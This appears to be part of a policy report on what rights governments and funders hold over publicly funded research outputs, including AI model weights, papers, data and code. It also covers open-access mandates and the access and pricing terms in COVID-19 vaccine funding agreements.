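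Two grants can carry different terms. The Congressional Research Service's *The Uniform Grants Regulation* explains that the general grant rules are guidance that each agency adopts through its own regulations, and that some agencies have never updated theirs to match changes in the guidance. An award also stays under the version in force when the agency made it, even if the proposed rewrite becomes final, according to the accounting firm BDO's *More Than a Funding Extension* (2026).

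A change that the White House budget office proposes in the Federal Register (2026) could also make a model's weights harder to obtain. It would add confidential business information to the material that funding recipients must safeguard. A university that has licensed the weights to a company as a trade secret could cite that duty when it refuses to share them.

### Rights under contracts

The standard data clause in civilian federal contracts gives the government "unlimited rights" in "data first produced in the performance of this contract". The clause defines data as recorded information in any form, including software, and a file of weights that a contractor trained for an agency fits that definition easily. Unlimited rights allow the government to use the file for any purpose and to let others do so, including the contractor's competitors.

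Under defence contracts, the government's rights depend more on who paid for the development. A contractor that developed something entirely with private money may restrict the Defense Department from disclosing the technical data, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intellectual Property and Technical Data in DOD Acquisitions*. Exceptions include data on an item's form, fit or function. If public and private money both paid for the development, the government normally gets "government purpose rights", which allow it to share the data for government work but not for commercial use. These rights usually become unlimited after five years. Procurement rules also extend Bayh-Dole's patent terms to contractors of every size, including large AI companies that sign ordinary research contracts.

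The government's rights are narrower when an agency buys an existing model. The government usually takes commercial software under the seller's normal licence, including any restrictions. If the seller's acceptable-use policy is part of a government-wide master agreement, an individual agency generally can't override it, according to Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026). Agencies can negotiate their own terms in a full competitive procurement, but they often avoid this for AI because it is slow.

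A right to use data also doesn't give the government a copy. The contract has to list the weights as a deliverable or include a clause that lets the agency order them later. The Defense Department learned this from aircraft. In *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, the lawyer Roland Trope describes a 2006 GAO report on the C-17, the F-22, and other weapons. The Army and Air Force had not acquired the technical data rights for some of them, so they depended on the original manufacturer and had trouble changing how they maintained those weapons.

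In August 2025 the department published a guide to acquiring intellectual property rights in AI systems. Trope explains that the department's usual rights cover data for operating, maintaining and installing equipment and for training users, but generally not for upgrading it. An AI system needs upgrades throughout its life, because new data or a new threat can make it less accurate. If the department could run the weights but not alter them, it would have to go back to the developer for each upgrade.

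### What other transaction agreements leave open

Other transaction agreements start without these defaults. As Lawfare notes, they fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for federal contracts, so if an agreement doesn't mention weights, no standard clause sets the government's rights to them.

Agencies have sometimes given up ordinary safeguards such as march-in rights and the government's free licence. Knowledge Ecology International (2020), a group that campaigns for access to medicines, obtained copies of four agreements for COVID-19 products, all of which limited or removed both rights.

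In July 2025 the Defense Department made its largest early deals with frontier AI companies, with awards worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Decoder reported that all four were agreements for prototypes. Anthropic described its own as a two-year agreement to develop prototypes "fine-tuned on DOD data". Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing model to a task. Under this agreement, the government contributes data and pays to adapt a model that the company has already built.

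Each agreement determines who keeps the adapted weights afterwards. The Intercept (2026) obtained more than 400 pages of paperwork on the four deals through a lawsuit, but many of the documents are heavily redacted, so the public can't tell whether the government would end up with a model it could run itself or only a subscription.

The parties can also negotiate how a model behaves. In another article, The Intercept (2026) describes a document in which the department sought a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was an earlier draft and that the department agreed to remove the wording before the final agreement. The Intercept had requested only final documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft.

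Anthropic and the department clashed in early 2026 over the terms of their agreement. Trope writes that the department responded with threats and punitive measures. In late March a federal district court found the measures unlawful and blocked them with a preliminary injunction. The dispute was partly about how far a developer may limit the government's use of its model. A licence to copy papers or practise patents would not have resolved that question.

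When a company runs the model on its own servers, the government also needs to know that the service will continue. Trope discusses this in connection with Project Maven, Google's contract to analyse drone footage, which thousands of its employees opposed. If the usual defence rules applied, Google had to "proceed diligently" with the work while any dispute was pending. An agency that relies on a hosted model under an "other transaction" agreement has to negotiate for that protection.

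### An example with mixed funding

Suppose a university team wins a $2 million federal grant and $3 million worth of free computing time on a government supercomputer. It patents a training method, publishes a paper about it, and pays pharmacists to write 200,000 questions and answers about drug interactions. It uses the method and the dataset to train a base model but doesn't release the weights.

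The university gives a spin-off company exclusive rights to the patent and the base weights. The company spends $15 million of private money fine-tuning the model and testing it with hospitals, then sells access through an interface. Two years later it raises the price tenfold, and a rival asks the government for help.

| Item | What the government can do | What the rival could get |
|---|---|---|
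| Patent on the training method | Use the method freely, or march in if one of the four grounds applies | A licence to train its own model with the method |
| Paper | Copy and publish it for federal purposes, or require a copy in a public repository | The ideas in it, apart from the patented method |
| Code | Use it, or let a contractor use it, for federal purposes | Nothing for sales to private hospitals |
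| Dataset | Obtain it and publish it | The dataset, if the government publishes it |
| Base weights | Obtain and publish them if they count as data produced under the award; otherwise probably nothing | The base model, if the government wins that argument |
| Fine-tuned weights | Nothing | Nothing |

The march-in right is the best known of these powers, but here it would only let the rival use the patented training method to build its own model. The company could keep answering hospitals' questions because it no longer needs that method. The data right would be more useful. If the government published the training questions and answers, the rival would save the cost of writing them, although the government could not publish any passages that the team had copied from a commercial drug guide.

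The supercomputer time doesn't change the rights in the table unless the machine's user agreement has its own terms. A funder that provides $3 million of computing under a short access form could have less claim on the model than one that gives $300,000 under a carefully written grant.

If the agency had used an ordinary civilian research contract instead of a grant, it would very probably have unlimited rights in the base weights. Under an other transaction agreement, its rights could be whatever the parties agreed to in writing. In both cases the company would keep the fine-tuned weights, unless it had used public money for some of the fine-tuning.

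The rival could also buy access to the product and train a model on its answers, though the company's terms of service would probably forbid that. Even some models with downloadable weights come with such a restriction, as the law firm Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) points out.

### What a march-in right for weights would need

Congress or a funding agency could create a march-in right that covers weights, but it would first need to define a funded model, so copying Bayh-Dole's wording would not be enough. Bayh-Dole defines a subject invention by the work done under the award, and the nearest equivalent for a model is the training run. A funded model could be any weights from a run that the award paid for or that used public machines, plus any later weights that start from them.

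This definition would include the spin-off's product, because fine-tuning starts from the base weights. It would exclude a model that someone trains from scratch after reading the paper. That seems right, since otherwise every model that used a published idea would count as funded. It would also exclude a model trained on the base model's answers, so a company could cheaply avoid the government's right by training one. Extending the right to everyone who trains on those answers would bind people with no connection to the grant who found the text on the web. A narrower rule could apply only to the recipient and its licensees, who have signed an agreement and can know its terms.

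Mixed funding makes it harder to decide which models the government's rights should cover. In the example, the public paid $5 million of the $20 million total, or 25%. Suppose only $500,000 of the company's $15 million went on computing. The public would then have paid $3 million of the $3.5 million spent on computing, or about 86%. A right that applied when public money covered half the total cost would not reach the fine-tuned model, but a right that applied when it covered half the computing cost would. Companies would also have a reason to arrange their accounts to stay below any such threshold.

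Bayh-Dole does not require calculating the government's share of the funding, because partial federal funding is enough to give the government rights. Applied to weights, this would expose the company's $15 million of work to a forced licence because of an earlier $5 million grant, a risk investors would take into account. The defence approach gives the government limited rights for five years and unlimited rights afterwards. This protects private investors better, but a language model may be outdated before the unlimited rights begin.

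A better starting point would be to limit the government's right to the publicly funded base weights, which can be separated from a company's fine-tuning. Subtracting the base weights from the fine-tuned ones leaves the company's changes, and developers sometimes store those changes in a separate file. A forced licence could then cover only what the public paid for. A rival receiving the licence would still need to do its own fine-tuning, so an agency facing a health emergency might want a second power to license the finished product in return for payment.

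Neither power would help if the base model was built on someone else's model. Many research teams begin with an open-weight model from a company, and Cooley notes that such licences may limit commercial use or the volume of use. A university can't pass on more rights than it received, so the funder would have to check the starting model's licence before work began.

The government's right would also depend on a deposited copy. A patent owner has already published a description of the invention, but the only complete description of a model is its weights, which the university could lose or delete. Patent law allows inventors with a similar problem to deposit microorganisms in a recognised collection when words can't describe them well enough. A funder could require the team to deposit the weights with a national laboratory or an independent custodian soon after training. The deposit would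 have to include the program that runs the model, since the weights are useless without it, and a way to confirm that nobody has altered the file. It would also need protection against theft.

A licensee can get a deposited model running much faster than it could set up a second factory for a drug like Fabrazyme, but it still needs to know how to format a question, which filters the developer placed around the model, and which tests the model failed. A grant could require the team to write this down as it works and to answer a licensee's questions for a few months at cost. Otherwise the licensee may have a working model without knowing when to distrust it.

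Finally, someone needs the hardware to run the model. At two bytes per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes of memory, so it needs at least two processors with 80 gigabytes each. A model with a trillion weights takes up 2,000 gigabytes and needs at least 25 of them. More generally, according to a foreword in the United Nations University report *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), an openly licensed system can stay out of reach of most people because the data, computing infrastructure and expertise are concentrated elsewhere.

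An agency could license only applicants that already have the hardware, but this would mostly favour large companies. It could also offer licensees time on public computers, the same kind of support that helped create the model. A small hospital group or a university could then use the licence, but the agency would need to budget for the computing time before the emergency.

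## Required publication of papers, data and code

An open-access mandate requires funding recipients to make their papers free to read. Funders use these mandates routinely and do not first have to show that anyone has failed, as they do before a march-in. By the end of 2024, NIH's mandate had put more than 1.5 million articles into PubMed Central, the agency's free archive, according to *The National Institutes of Health Public Access Policy* (2024).

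### Deposit, embargo, licence and penalty

NIH's current policy requires authors to send PubMed Central the accepted manuscript, which is the text after peer review but before the journal's typesetting. The archive releases it on the day the journal publishes the article. The previous policy allowed an embargo of up to 12 months, during which only subscribers could read the paper.

The NIH Public Access Policy applies to papers funded by any amount of NIH money. It has no end date, so it covers papers published years after the grant has closed. The University of Iowa's *Notice of Updated Effective Date for the 2024 NIH Public Access Policy* also lists other transaction agreements among the awards covered, so the policy can apply to work that Bayh-Dole does not cover.

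Public access to a paper does not always include the right to reuse it. When authors deposit a paper, they give NIH a licence that mirrors the federal purpose licence, as Washington University's Becker Medical Library explains. NIH can then post the text and convert it into formats that software can search. But NIH does not require authors to license the paper to the public, so someone who wants to translate and republish all of it may still need the copyright owner's permission. In Britain, UKRI (2023) requires a CC BY licence, which allows reuse, including commercial reuse, if the user credits the author.

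Papers also need lasting licences to stay freely available. In March 2020, science advisers from 12 countries urged publishers to make their COVID-19 papers free, and more than 50 publishers and scholarly societies did so through PubMed Central. About two-thirds of those papers had special licences that expired in May 2023, and the archive removed the papers, according to GAO's *Federal Research* (2026).

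NIH pays most grants in yearly instalments. It can delay the next instalment when a paper is missing, or count the lapse against the researcher in later funding decisions, as UW–Madison Libraries' *NIH Public Access Policy Changes Coming July 1, 2025* (2025) warned. Compliance is easy to check because a paper is either in the archive or not.

Vincent Larivière and Cassidy Sugimoto measured compliance in *Do authors comply when funders enforce open access to research?* (Nature, 2018). They identified more than 1.3 million papers covered by 12 funders' open-access mandates and found that about two-thirds were free to read. The rate was around 90% for NIH and the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, both of which withhold money from authors who don't comply. It was 23% for Canada's Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council. Enforcement probably explains part of the gap, but medicine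 also had a well-run archive that the social sciences lacked.

### The American rules since 2008

Congress ordered the NIH mandate in a spending law for 2008 and made it permanent the next year. In February 2013 the White House science office told every agency that spent more than $100 million a year on research to write a similar policy, with an embargo of up to 12 months. In August 2022 it extended the instruction to all agencies that fund research, ended the embargo and added the data behind the papers. NIH planned to comply from 31 December 2025, then brought the date forward to 1 July 2025.

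Seven of the nine agencies GAO checked had plans or policies in effect by the end of 2025, while the Transportation Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission were still drafting theirs in April 2026. Two of the seven, the Agriculture Department and the National Science Foundation, had not fully explained what readers may do with the papers. The foundation's omission matters more for AI because the foundation funds much of the country's academic computer science.

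NIH's deposit requirement is more secure than its ban on embargoes. The statute allows a delay of up to 12 months, so a future director could restore the embargo but could not end free access without Congress. Other agencies rely mostly on the White House memos, which a later administration can withdraw.

On 3 December 2026, NIH announced that it would propose requiring authors to post a preprint, the version before peer review, when they submit a paper to a journal. Marcum (2026), in *NIH Finally Gets Serious About Preprints*, welcomes the idea because years of optional guidance produced uneven uptake. He also wants peer-reviewed preprints to satisfy the statute, so that authors could comply without publishing in a journal. The rule would change little in AI, where researchers routinely post preprints.

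### Fees

A 12-month embargo worked for subscription journals because libraries kept paying for the newest papers. Almost all the commercial publishers that GAO interviewed said they would offer federally funded authors only publishing options that charge a fee if there were no embargo. Average fees in 2024 were about $3,025 in fully open journals and $4,072 in hybrid journals, which sell subscriptions and also charge authors to make single articles free to read. GAO estimates that the nine agencies paid about $295 million in such fees that year. If every paper had carried a fee, the agencies would have paid $607 million to $715 million.

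Fees also reward publishers for accepting more papers. One large American publisher bought an open-access company in 2021 and retracted more than 11,000 articles after discovering widespread fraud.

SPARC (2026), a coalition that campaigns for open access, objects that GAO treats one business model as fixed. Agency officials also told GAO that an author can comply by depositing the manuscript at no cost. This works only if the journal allows it, and Shaw (2026), a research policy librarian at Northwestern University, calls such journals "relatively uncommon" in *Ready to Publish?*. If the journal doesn't allow it, the author can pay as much as $12,850, break the rule or publish elsewhere.

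The government may soon stop paying publication fees. NIH announced in 2025 that it would cap them, with options that included $2,000 a paper or 0.8% of the award, but in December 2025 it was still considering more than 900 comments. The White House budget office's proposed rewrite of the grant rules would go further and make publication costs generally ineligible for grant money, according to PLOS (2026), a non-profit publisher of open-access journals. The rewrite was still a proposal on 7 December 2026 (McLean, 2026, *Proposed OMB rule would upend scientific research, experts say*). An agency that bans embargoes and also refuses to pay fees is relying on publishers to give up one or the other.

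This dispute affects AI researchers less than medical researchers, because the main AI conferences put their papers online for free. The 2022 memo covers some peer-reviewed conference papers as well as journal articles.

### Plan S, UKRI and Horizon Europe

Plan S is an agreement among a group of research funders called cOAlition S. They launched it in 2018, and since 2021 they have required immediate open access to the papers they fund, according to cOAlition S (2025). UKRI, a member, lets authors either publish open access in the journal or deposit the accepted manuscript with a CC BY licence and no embargo. An author who deposits the manuscript must include a statement about the licence in the submission, so the publisher knows about it before accepting the paper. If the publisher later refuses, the author should report it to UKRI.

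UKRI's policy has two gaps that matter for AI. It does not cover articles that mainly describe software, a method or a dataset, although UKRI is considering whether to add them. It also does not bind researchers whose only support was the use of UKRI-funded equipment or facilities, unless the facility has its own rule. A team could train a model on a publicly funded supercomputer and describe the software in a journal, and the policy would not require it to make anything freely available.

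Horizon Europe also requires papers to be free to read as soon as they are published. Data must be "as open as possible, as closed as necessary", so recipients share data by default but can keep some closed to protect personal information, security or a commercial plan if they give the reason in a data management plan. This rule suits projects with very different kinds of data, but recipients draft the justification themselves, and a funder needs technical staff to challenge it.

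| | NIH | UKRI | Horizon Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| When papers become free | On publication | On publication | On publication |
| Licence to readers | None required | CC BY | CC BY or equivalent |
| Data | A sharing plan, under a separate policy | A statement on access to the data | Open unless the recipient justifies closing them |
| Penalty | Delayed instalments, weaker future bids | General power to impose sanctions | A cut in the grant |

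cOAlition S, the group of funders behind Plan S, is rethinking its approach. A study it commissioned found that Europe's shift had mainly pushed papers into hybrid journals, where institutions can pay twice, once to subscribe and once to publish. According to GAO, cOAlition S stopped allowing its researchers to pay hybrid fees from the start of 2025. UKRI still pays them under agreements approved by Jisc, the British universities' negotiating body. The coalition's strategy for 2026 to 2030 keeps the aim of immediate access. It also includes a review of Plan S's principles and more support for preprints and for journals that charge neither authors nor readers, according to FCCN, a unit of Portugal's research funder.

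### Conflict with Bayh-Dole and publishers' rights

Publishers argue that the US government has no right to give these papers away. In *Public Access, Copyright, and Publications Reporting Federally Funded Research*, their trade association, STM, reads the federal purpose licence as covering only the government's internal use. On this view, an agency that wants to distribute something for free should buy it under a contract, and one that posts papers anyway owes the copyright owners compensation. STM also considers mandates contrary to Bayh-Dole, which leaves the development of research to the private sector. *IP Scholars File Comments with OSTP on Public Access to Scholarly Publications* (2020), from C-IP2, a law centre at George Mason University, argues that Bayh-Dole leaves the recipient in control of all research results, including data. It also compares journals to companies that commercialise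 inventions, since both need private investment.

Authors Alliance's *Why Bayh-Dole has nothing to do with public access to articles* (2025) replies that Bayh-Dole governs inventions, not papers. The grant regulation treats copyright and patents in separate paragraphs, and the copyright paragraph expressly lets agencies require deposit in a public repository. STM's narrow reading is hard to reconcile with that provision. The licence also predates the Act it supposedly violates, since agencies have had it in their regulations since 1976, as Harbeson notes in *Open Access and U.S. Federal Information Policy*. Publishers could still challenge the regulation in court, but they would have a harder time against NIH because Congress itself ordered the deposit.

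Free access on the day of publication doesn't increase a university's risk of losing a patent, though some universities worry that it could. An inventor generally can't patent what the public already knows, and a paper behind a paywall also counts as public. Authors Alliance cites a court that treated a dissertation on the shelf of a German university library as a publication, and another case in which an inventor had handed a paper to only six people. NIH's preprint proposal would increase the risk because it moves disclosure forward by months. US law gives inventors a year after their own disclosure to file, but European law generally gives them no such period, so universities would need to file before the author submits the paper.

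STM's other point is that a university might be unable to license a paper to the government because its authors had already signed their copyright over to a journal. Stanford had a similar problem with patent rights in *Stanford v. Roche* (2011), where the Supreme Court ruled that a university does not automatically own an invention its researcher made with federal money. Stanford lost because the researcher had only promised to assign his rights to Stanford, but had assigned them to a company. Authors Alliance answers that most university policies already take a non-exclusive licence from staff, which has priority over a later publishing contract. A university with a careless policy does have this problem, but can fix it by rewriting the policy.

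### Effects on later research

GAO found that other researchers cited free NIH-funded papers 37% more often than paywalled ones, after adjusting for field. But authors may pay to make their best work free to read, so the quality of the papers could explain some of the difference. Three studies come closer to isolating the effect of access, because something other than the quality of the work determined who could use it.

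*The Impact of Open Access Mandates on Invention* (Kevin Bryan and Yasin Ozcan, 2021) compares how often patents cited NIH-funded articles before and after the NIH's 2008 open-access mandate, using articles the mandate did not cover as a comparison group. Patent citations to the funded articles rose by 12% to 27%. Citations in academic papers did not change, which makes sense if professors already had library subscriptions and many inventors did not.

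This is good evidence that free papers reach industry. It is weaker evidence about AI research itself, where most papers were free before any funder required it. A mandate probably helps more where people apply AI to a field with expensive journals, such as medicine. Patent citations also don't count companies that build on a paper without patenting anything.

In *Of Mice and Academics* (2016), Fiona Murray, Philippe Aghion and colleagues studied the effects of easier access to research tools. DuPont controlled the rights to mice engineered to develop cancer and to a technique for switching off a gene in chosen tissues of a mouse, and it imposed restrictive terms on both. In 1998 and 1999, NIH negotiated agreements that let academic scientists use and share them easily. Compared with research on other engineered mice, research that built on these attracted more newcomers and explored a wider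 range of topics. Scientists did not create fewer new kinds of engineered mice as a result.

Laboratory mice resemble AI models more than papers do, because scientists run experiments on both mice and models. The study suggests that cheap academic access to models would bring in researchers with different questions. But DuPont kept its commercial rights, so the result can't show how a company would respond if its competitors also got the tool. Sharing laboratory mice also didn't raise the concerns about misuse that sharing AI models does.

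Heidi Williams's *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013) estimates how restrictions on genetic data affected later work. The company Celera raced the public Human Genome Project to sequence human genes. It sold access to its sequences under contracts that restricted sharing, until the public project had published the same genes by 2003. Williams compared genes that Celera had held with genes that had always been public, and found that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development, such as diagnostic tests, by about 20% to 30%. The shortfall persisted after the data became free.

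A restriction of about two years therefore had a lasting negative effect, which counts against long periods of exclusive use for publicly funded datasets. Williams could not say whether Celera harmed science overall, since competition from the company may have sped up the public project. The comparison with AI is also loose, because a researcher who can't get one set of training text can often use another, but a scientist who studies a particular disease can't substitute a different gene.

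The effect on later research seems to depend on the kind of restriction. In *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (2019), Bhaven Sampat and Williams compared genes in successful and unsuccessful patent applications and found that, on average, gene patents had no important effect on later research. Celera's contracts, unlike patents, kept the information itself from circulating, and the secrecy around most commercial AI models has the same effect.

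### Promises to share data and code

Mandates for data are usually weaker than mandates for papers. NIH's open-access policy covers only articles, and a separate 2023 policy covers data, as UCSF Library explains. UKRI requires each article to include a data access statement but does not prescribe its content, so authors can write that the data are available on request.

In *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement* (2022), Mirko Gabelica and colleagues tested whether researchers keep promises to share their data. They requested the data behind 1,792 biomedical papers whose authors had said they would share it, and about 7% did. In *An empirical analysis of journal policy effectiveness for computational reproducibility* (2018), Victoria Stodden and colleagues tested a firmer rule, the journal Science's requirement that authors share data and code. They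 requested both for 204 papers published after the requirement began. They obtained material for 44% of the papers and estimated that they could reproduce the findings of 26% of the 204.

Both results favour requiring researchers to deposit data and code before publication, as NIH does with papers. Reviewers can check a deposit in minutes, while a promise to share can't be checked until someone requests the files, often after the student who ran the analysis has left.

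AI researchers share code more readily. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau et al., 2021) describes how NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, began in 2019 to expect code with accepted papers without requiring it. The share of accepted papers with code rose from under half to nearly three-quarters in a year. That is a high rate for a voluntary policy, though a link to code does not guarantee that the code runs or that it includes the data.

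Publishing safety research data can spoil them. If a funded team posts all its test questions, a developer may train a model on them, perhaps by accident while collecting web pages, and the model's later scores on the test will mean little. A funder could instead have the team publish its method and some sample questions, and deposit the remaining questions with a custodian who gives them to other testers.

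### Reproducing a large model

With the paper, data and code for the toy spam filter, a reader can retrain it on a laptop in seconds and check whether the four weights come out about the same. Most readers could not repeat the main experiment for a large language model, even with its paper, data and code.

Meta reported that training the largest of its Llama 3.1 models in 2024 took 30.84 million processor-hours. A university laboratory with 64 processors of the same kind would need about 55 years to do the same. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the run would cost about $62 million. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using only about 2.8 million processor-hours to train its V3 model, which would still take the same laboratory five years. DeepSeek's figure also excludes the earlier experiments used to decide how to train the model.

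Computing power is the largest obstacle to repeating a training run. The developer may also be unable to publish the training text, because much of it belongs to other people, and the code may depend on a particular cluster of machines. Even with the same data and code, a second run would give different weights, because the order of the data and small rounding differences change the result. The reader would have to compare the two models' test scores and decide how large a difference to accept.

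A reader with modest equipment can still train a small version of the model. This can fairly test whether one training method beats another, provided the advantage does not depend on the model's size. It can't test claims about abilities that appear only in the large model, which are often the claims that matter for safety.

Funders can narrow the gap at the proposal stage by requiring the team to publish its training log, which records settings and errors throughout the run, and copies of the model saved at several points along the way if releasing them is safe. They can also reserve computing time for an independent team to check the work. At $2 per processor-hour, 5% of a $3 million allocation would buy 75,000 hours, enough for many small training runs but for less than 3% of DeepSeek's.

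Testing what a finished model does costs much less than training it, because running the model takes a tiny fraction of the computing power. Outsiders need the model's weights or an interface to them to run such tests, and the publication rules of NIH, UKRI and Horizon Europe do not specifically require either.

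## Access and price terms in vaccine and drug funding

A funder can also write its demands into the agreement before it pays. These terms can set a product's price, specify who must have access to it and cover know-how, which a march-in licence cannot do. To enforce them, the funder has to prove only that the recipient broke the agreement, not that one of Bayh-Dole's four grounds applies. But a contract binds only the parties that sign it, and a company with other sources of money can refuse to sign. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments and charities funded several vaccines at once on very different terms, which allows a comparison.

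### The US vaccine contracts

Operation Warp Speed was the US programme to develop and buy COVID-19 vaccines. The Defense Department and HHS ran it and had committed at least $20 billion by 14 March 2021, according to GAO's *COVID-19 Vaccines*.

The programme relied heavily on purchase guarantees. The government ordered doses before anyone knew whether a vaccine worked, so companies could start mass production while trials were still running. NPR's *Pfizer's Coronavirus Vaccine Supply Contract Excludes Many Taxpayer Protections* reports that Pfizer would receive $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, or $19.50 each, but only if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the vaccine. The programme's other contracts paid the company whether or not its vaccine was cleared.

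The guarantees worked for Americans. The FDA authorised Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December 2020 and Moderna's a week later, and by 27 March 2021 health workers had given about 148 million doses. By then the US government had contracts for more than a billion doses, all for its own population, as Halabi, Gostin and colleagues note in *The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations* (2023).

A purchase contract limits the price only while the government is buying. After the government stopped buying the vaccines in 2023, Pfizer and Moderna both set US list prices above $100 a dose. Some contracts had broader price terms. Pink Sheet's *Reference Pricing Clauses In US COVID-19 Contracts Leave Drug Industry Vulnerable* reports that at least three companies accepted clauses tying the US price to prices abroad, and that one accepted wording that could let the government alone "determine a fair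 and reasonable price".

The government often gave up its usual rights to the technology. GAO found that by March 2021 three departments had committed at least $12.5 billion to the pandemic response through other transaction agreements. According to Knowledge Ecology International (KEI), even the definition of "practical application", which petitions about price rely on, was generally renegotiated in the agreements it obtained. Officials blacked out much of the text on the public's rights in inventions before giving KEI a copy of a $1.3 billion agreement with Johnson & Johnson, so outsiders can't tell which rights the government kept.

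Pfizer's contract explicitly ruled out march-in rights and gave the company all the data it generated. HHS told NPR that the government had paid for doses, not research, and so had no claim to the intellectual property. This is a fair answer for inventions that Pfizer and its partner BioNTech had already made with their own money. It is less convincing for anything they might invent while filling the order. HHS thought such inventions unlikely, but the contract let Pfizer keep them as trade secrets.

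According to BioPharma Dive, Moderna's contract with BARDA, the HHS agency that funds emergency medicines, was the only one KEI analysed that kept the full Bayh-Dole rights. The consumer group Public Citizen argues in *Sharing the NIH-Moderna Vaccine Recipe* that the government also appeared to hold unlimited rights in the data on large-scale manufacturing, including the commercial recipe, though a lack of transparency about the contract limited its analysis. The government never shared that recipe with other manufacturers, so Moderna's contract did no more for production abroad than Pfizer's did.

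### The dispute between NIH and Moderna

The public also had a possible claim on Moderna's vaccine that did not depend on any contract. NIH scientists worked on the vaccine with the company from January 2020, and NIH said three of them helped design its genetic sequence. Moderna told the patent office in 2021 that only its own employees had invented the sequence.

Under US law, each owner of a shared patent may license it without the others' consent. If the patent had named even one NIH scientist, the government could have licensed any manufacturer it chose, without a hearing or any of the march-in grounds. Without a share in the patent, the public had few options. Perrone (2022) argues that Bayh-Dole's march-in right and government licence offered little help in making the vaccine available or affordable.

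Moderna let the patent application lapse in December 2021, before the patent office or a court had decided who invented the sequence. A year later, Moderna licensed different patents from the NIH, covering a way to hold the coronavirus's spike protein in the shape that best trains the immune system. Moderna made a $400 million catch-up payment and agreed to pay royalties, according to Fierce Pharma's *Moderna pays US government $400M catch-up payment under new COVID-19 vaccine license*. Lawrence Gostin, a health law professor at Georgetown University, called it "a small token in the right direction" in *After long delay, Moderna pays NIH for COVID vaccine technique* (2023). The announced terms did not lower the vaccine's price or let anyone else make it.

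The government could have to pay for Moderna's use of other companies' patents. Under Section 1498 of the US judicial code, when a company makes goods for the government with the government's consent, a patent owner must sue the government over those goods, not the company. Moderna relied on this law when Arbutus and Genevant sued it over the fatty particles that carry mRNA into cells. According to *A return to normalcy*, Moderna settled for $950 million, plus another $1.3 billion that depends on its Section 1498 appeal. A funder that does not want to take on such claims has to say so in the purchase contract.

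### The Oxford and AstraZeneca pledge

The University of Oxford licensed its COVID-19 vaccine to AstraZeneca on the condition that the company sell it at no profit during the pandemic and give priority to low- and middle-income countries. Part of the pressure for these terms came from the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which had funded Oxford's earlier work on a related coronavirus. Governments and foundations set up CEPI in 2017, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, to pay for vaccines that companies have little commercial reason to develop. CEPI's own agreement with AstraZeneca let it audit the no-profit calculation.

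AstraZeneca largely kept the promise. Halabi and colleagues report that by 21 January 2022 the company and its partners had supplied 2.5 billion doses to 170 countries, and that about two-thirds of the doses went to low- and lower-middle-income countries.

AstraZeneca's pledge to sell its COVID-19 vaccine at no profit still had gaps. It did not require equal prices, and in early 2021 South Africa reportedly paid $5.25 a dose while the European Union paid a little over $2. The duty also ended with the pandemic, and in November 2021 AstraZeneca said it would start to take a modest profit on new orders while keeping the no-profit price for poorer countries. The company also could not stop governments from restricting exports. Its largest licensee, the Serum Institute of India, was supposed to supply much of the developing world, but India halted vaccine exports for months in 2021 during its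 own wave of infections.

### CEPI's equitable-access terms

CEPI's policy is that vaccines should go first to the people who need them to end an outbreak, whether or not they can pay. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) helped shape the first version, which MSF said contained enforceable commitments on price and intellectual property. CEPI's board replaced that version in December 2018 after complaints from industry. MSF called the change "an alarming step backwards", and CEPI answered that the first policy had put off potential partners, according to CIDRAP's *MSF questions affordable access to CEPI-supported vaccines*.

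Much of the disagreement was about secrecy. Under the first policy, CEPI would publish a summary of each agreement's access terms unless its board approved an exception. A draft in October 2018 no longer required board approval for exceptions. An MSF critic told Devex, in *Battle over CEPI's access to vaccines policy deepens*, that the two-page policy that followed had "basically nothing in it". Most of the detail moved into individual contracts, which outsiders could not easily check.

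Halabi and colleagues read 28 CEPI agreements with 17 partners, but interviewed only CEPI's own people and not the companies. In the first weeks of the pandemic, CEPI made small, fast awards with broad expectations about access. Later awards were larger and had firmer terms, including payment in stages, joint monitoring and a "public health licence", which let CEPI give the project's results to another manufacturer if the first failed to keep its commitments. CEPI also secured first refusal on the doses it had paid for, on behalf of COVAX, the scheme through which rich and poor countries were meant to buy vaccines together.

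CEPI got better terms from universities and small biotechnology companies than from large manufacturers. It gave Moderna nearly $1 million in January 2020 but did not follow up with a large award, and Moderna went on to develop its vaccine with far larger sums from the US government. CEPI committed up to $399 million to Novavax and had a much stronger claim on its doses, but the World Health Organization (WHO) did not clear that vaccine for emergency use until December 2021. COVAX had aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of that year and had shipped about 1.1 billion by mid-January 2022. Halabi and colleagues blame the shortfall partly on rich governments, which bought directly from the companies instead of through COVAX.

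CEPI has since made its terms more specific. According to its *Equitable Access Framework* (2023), CEPI increasingly seeks to cap the price for poorer countries at the cost of production plus a fixed percentage, and to audit that cost where it can. In one agreement, a company made a promise that is much easier to check than "equitable access", which was to release 100,000 doses in an affected area within eight weeks of showing that its vaccine worked.

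The framework also acknowledges that large companies resist step-in rights, because the technology behind one vaccine often supports their other products. A company may also carry on without CEPI's money, which makes the right hard to use. CEPI therefore now often negotiates a first right to fund further development, so it can pay to keep a project going instead of taking it over. Public Citizen's *Letter to CEPI* asked for more disclosure, and CEPI (2024) replied that its leverage over access depends on how early and how much it invests.

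### The Gates Foundation's global access terms

The Gates Foundation requires its grantees to share what they learn promptly and widely, and to make funded products available at an affordable price to the people most in need in developing countries. These duties begin with the grant, even if a laboratory is years away from a product. Public funders have set similar terms. An Indian agency that supports biotechnology companies requires results to be "accessible at an affordable price to people most in need within developing countries", according to a survey by DNDi, a non-profit that develops drugs for neglected diseases (*Implementing Article 9.5 of the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, 2026).

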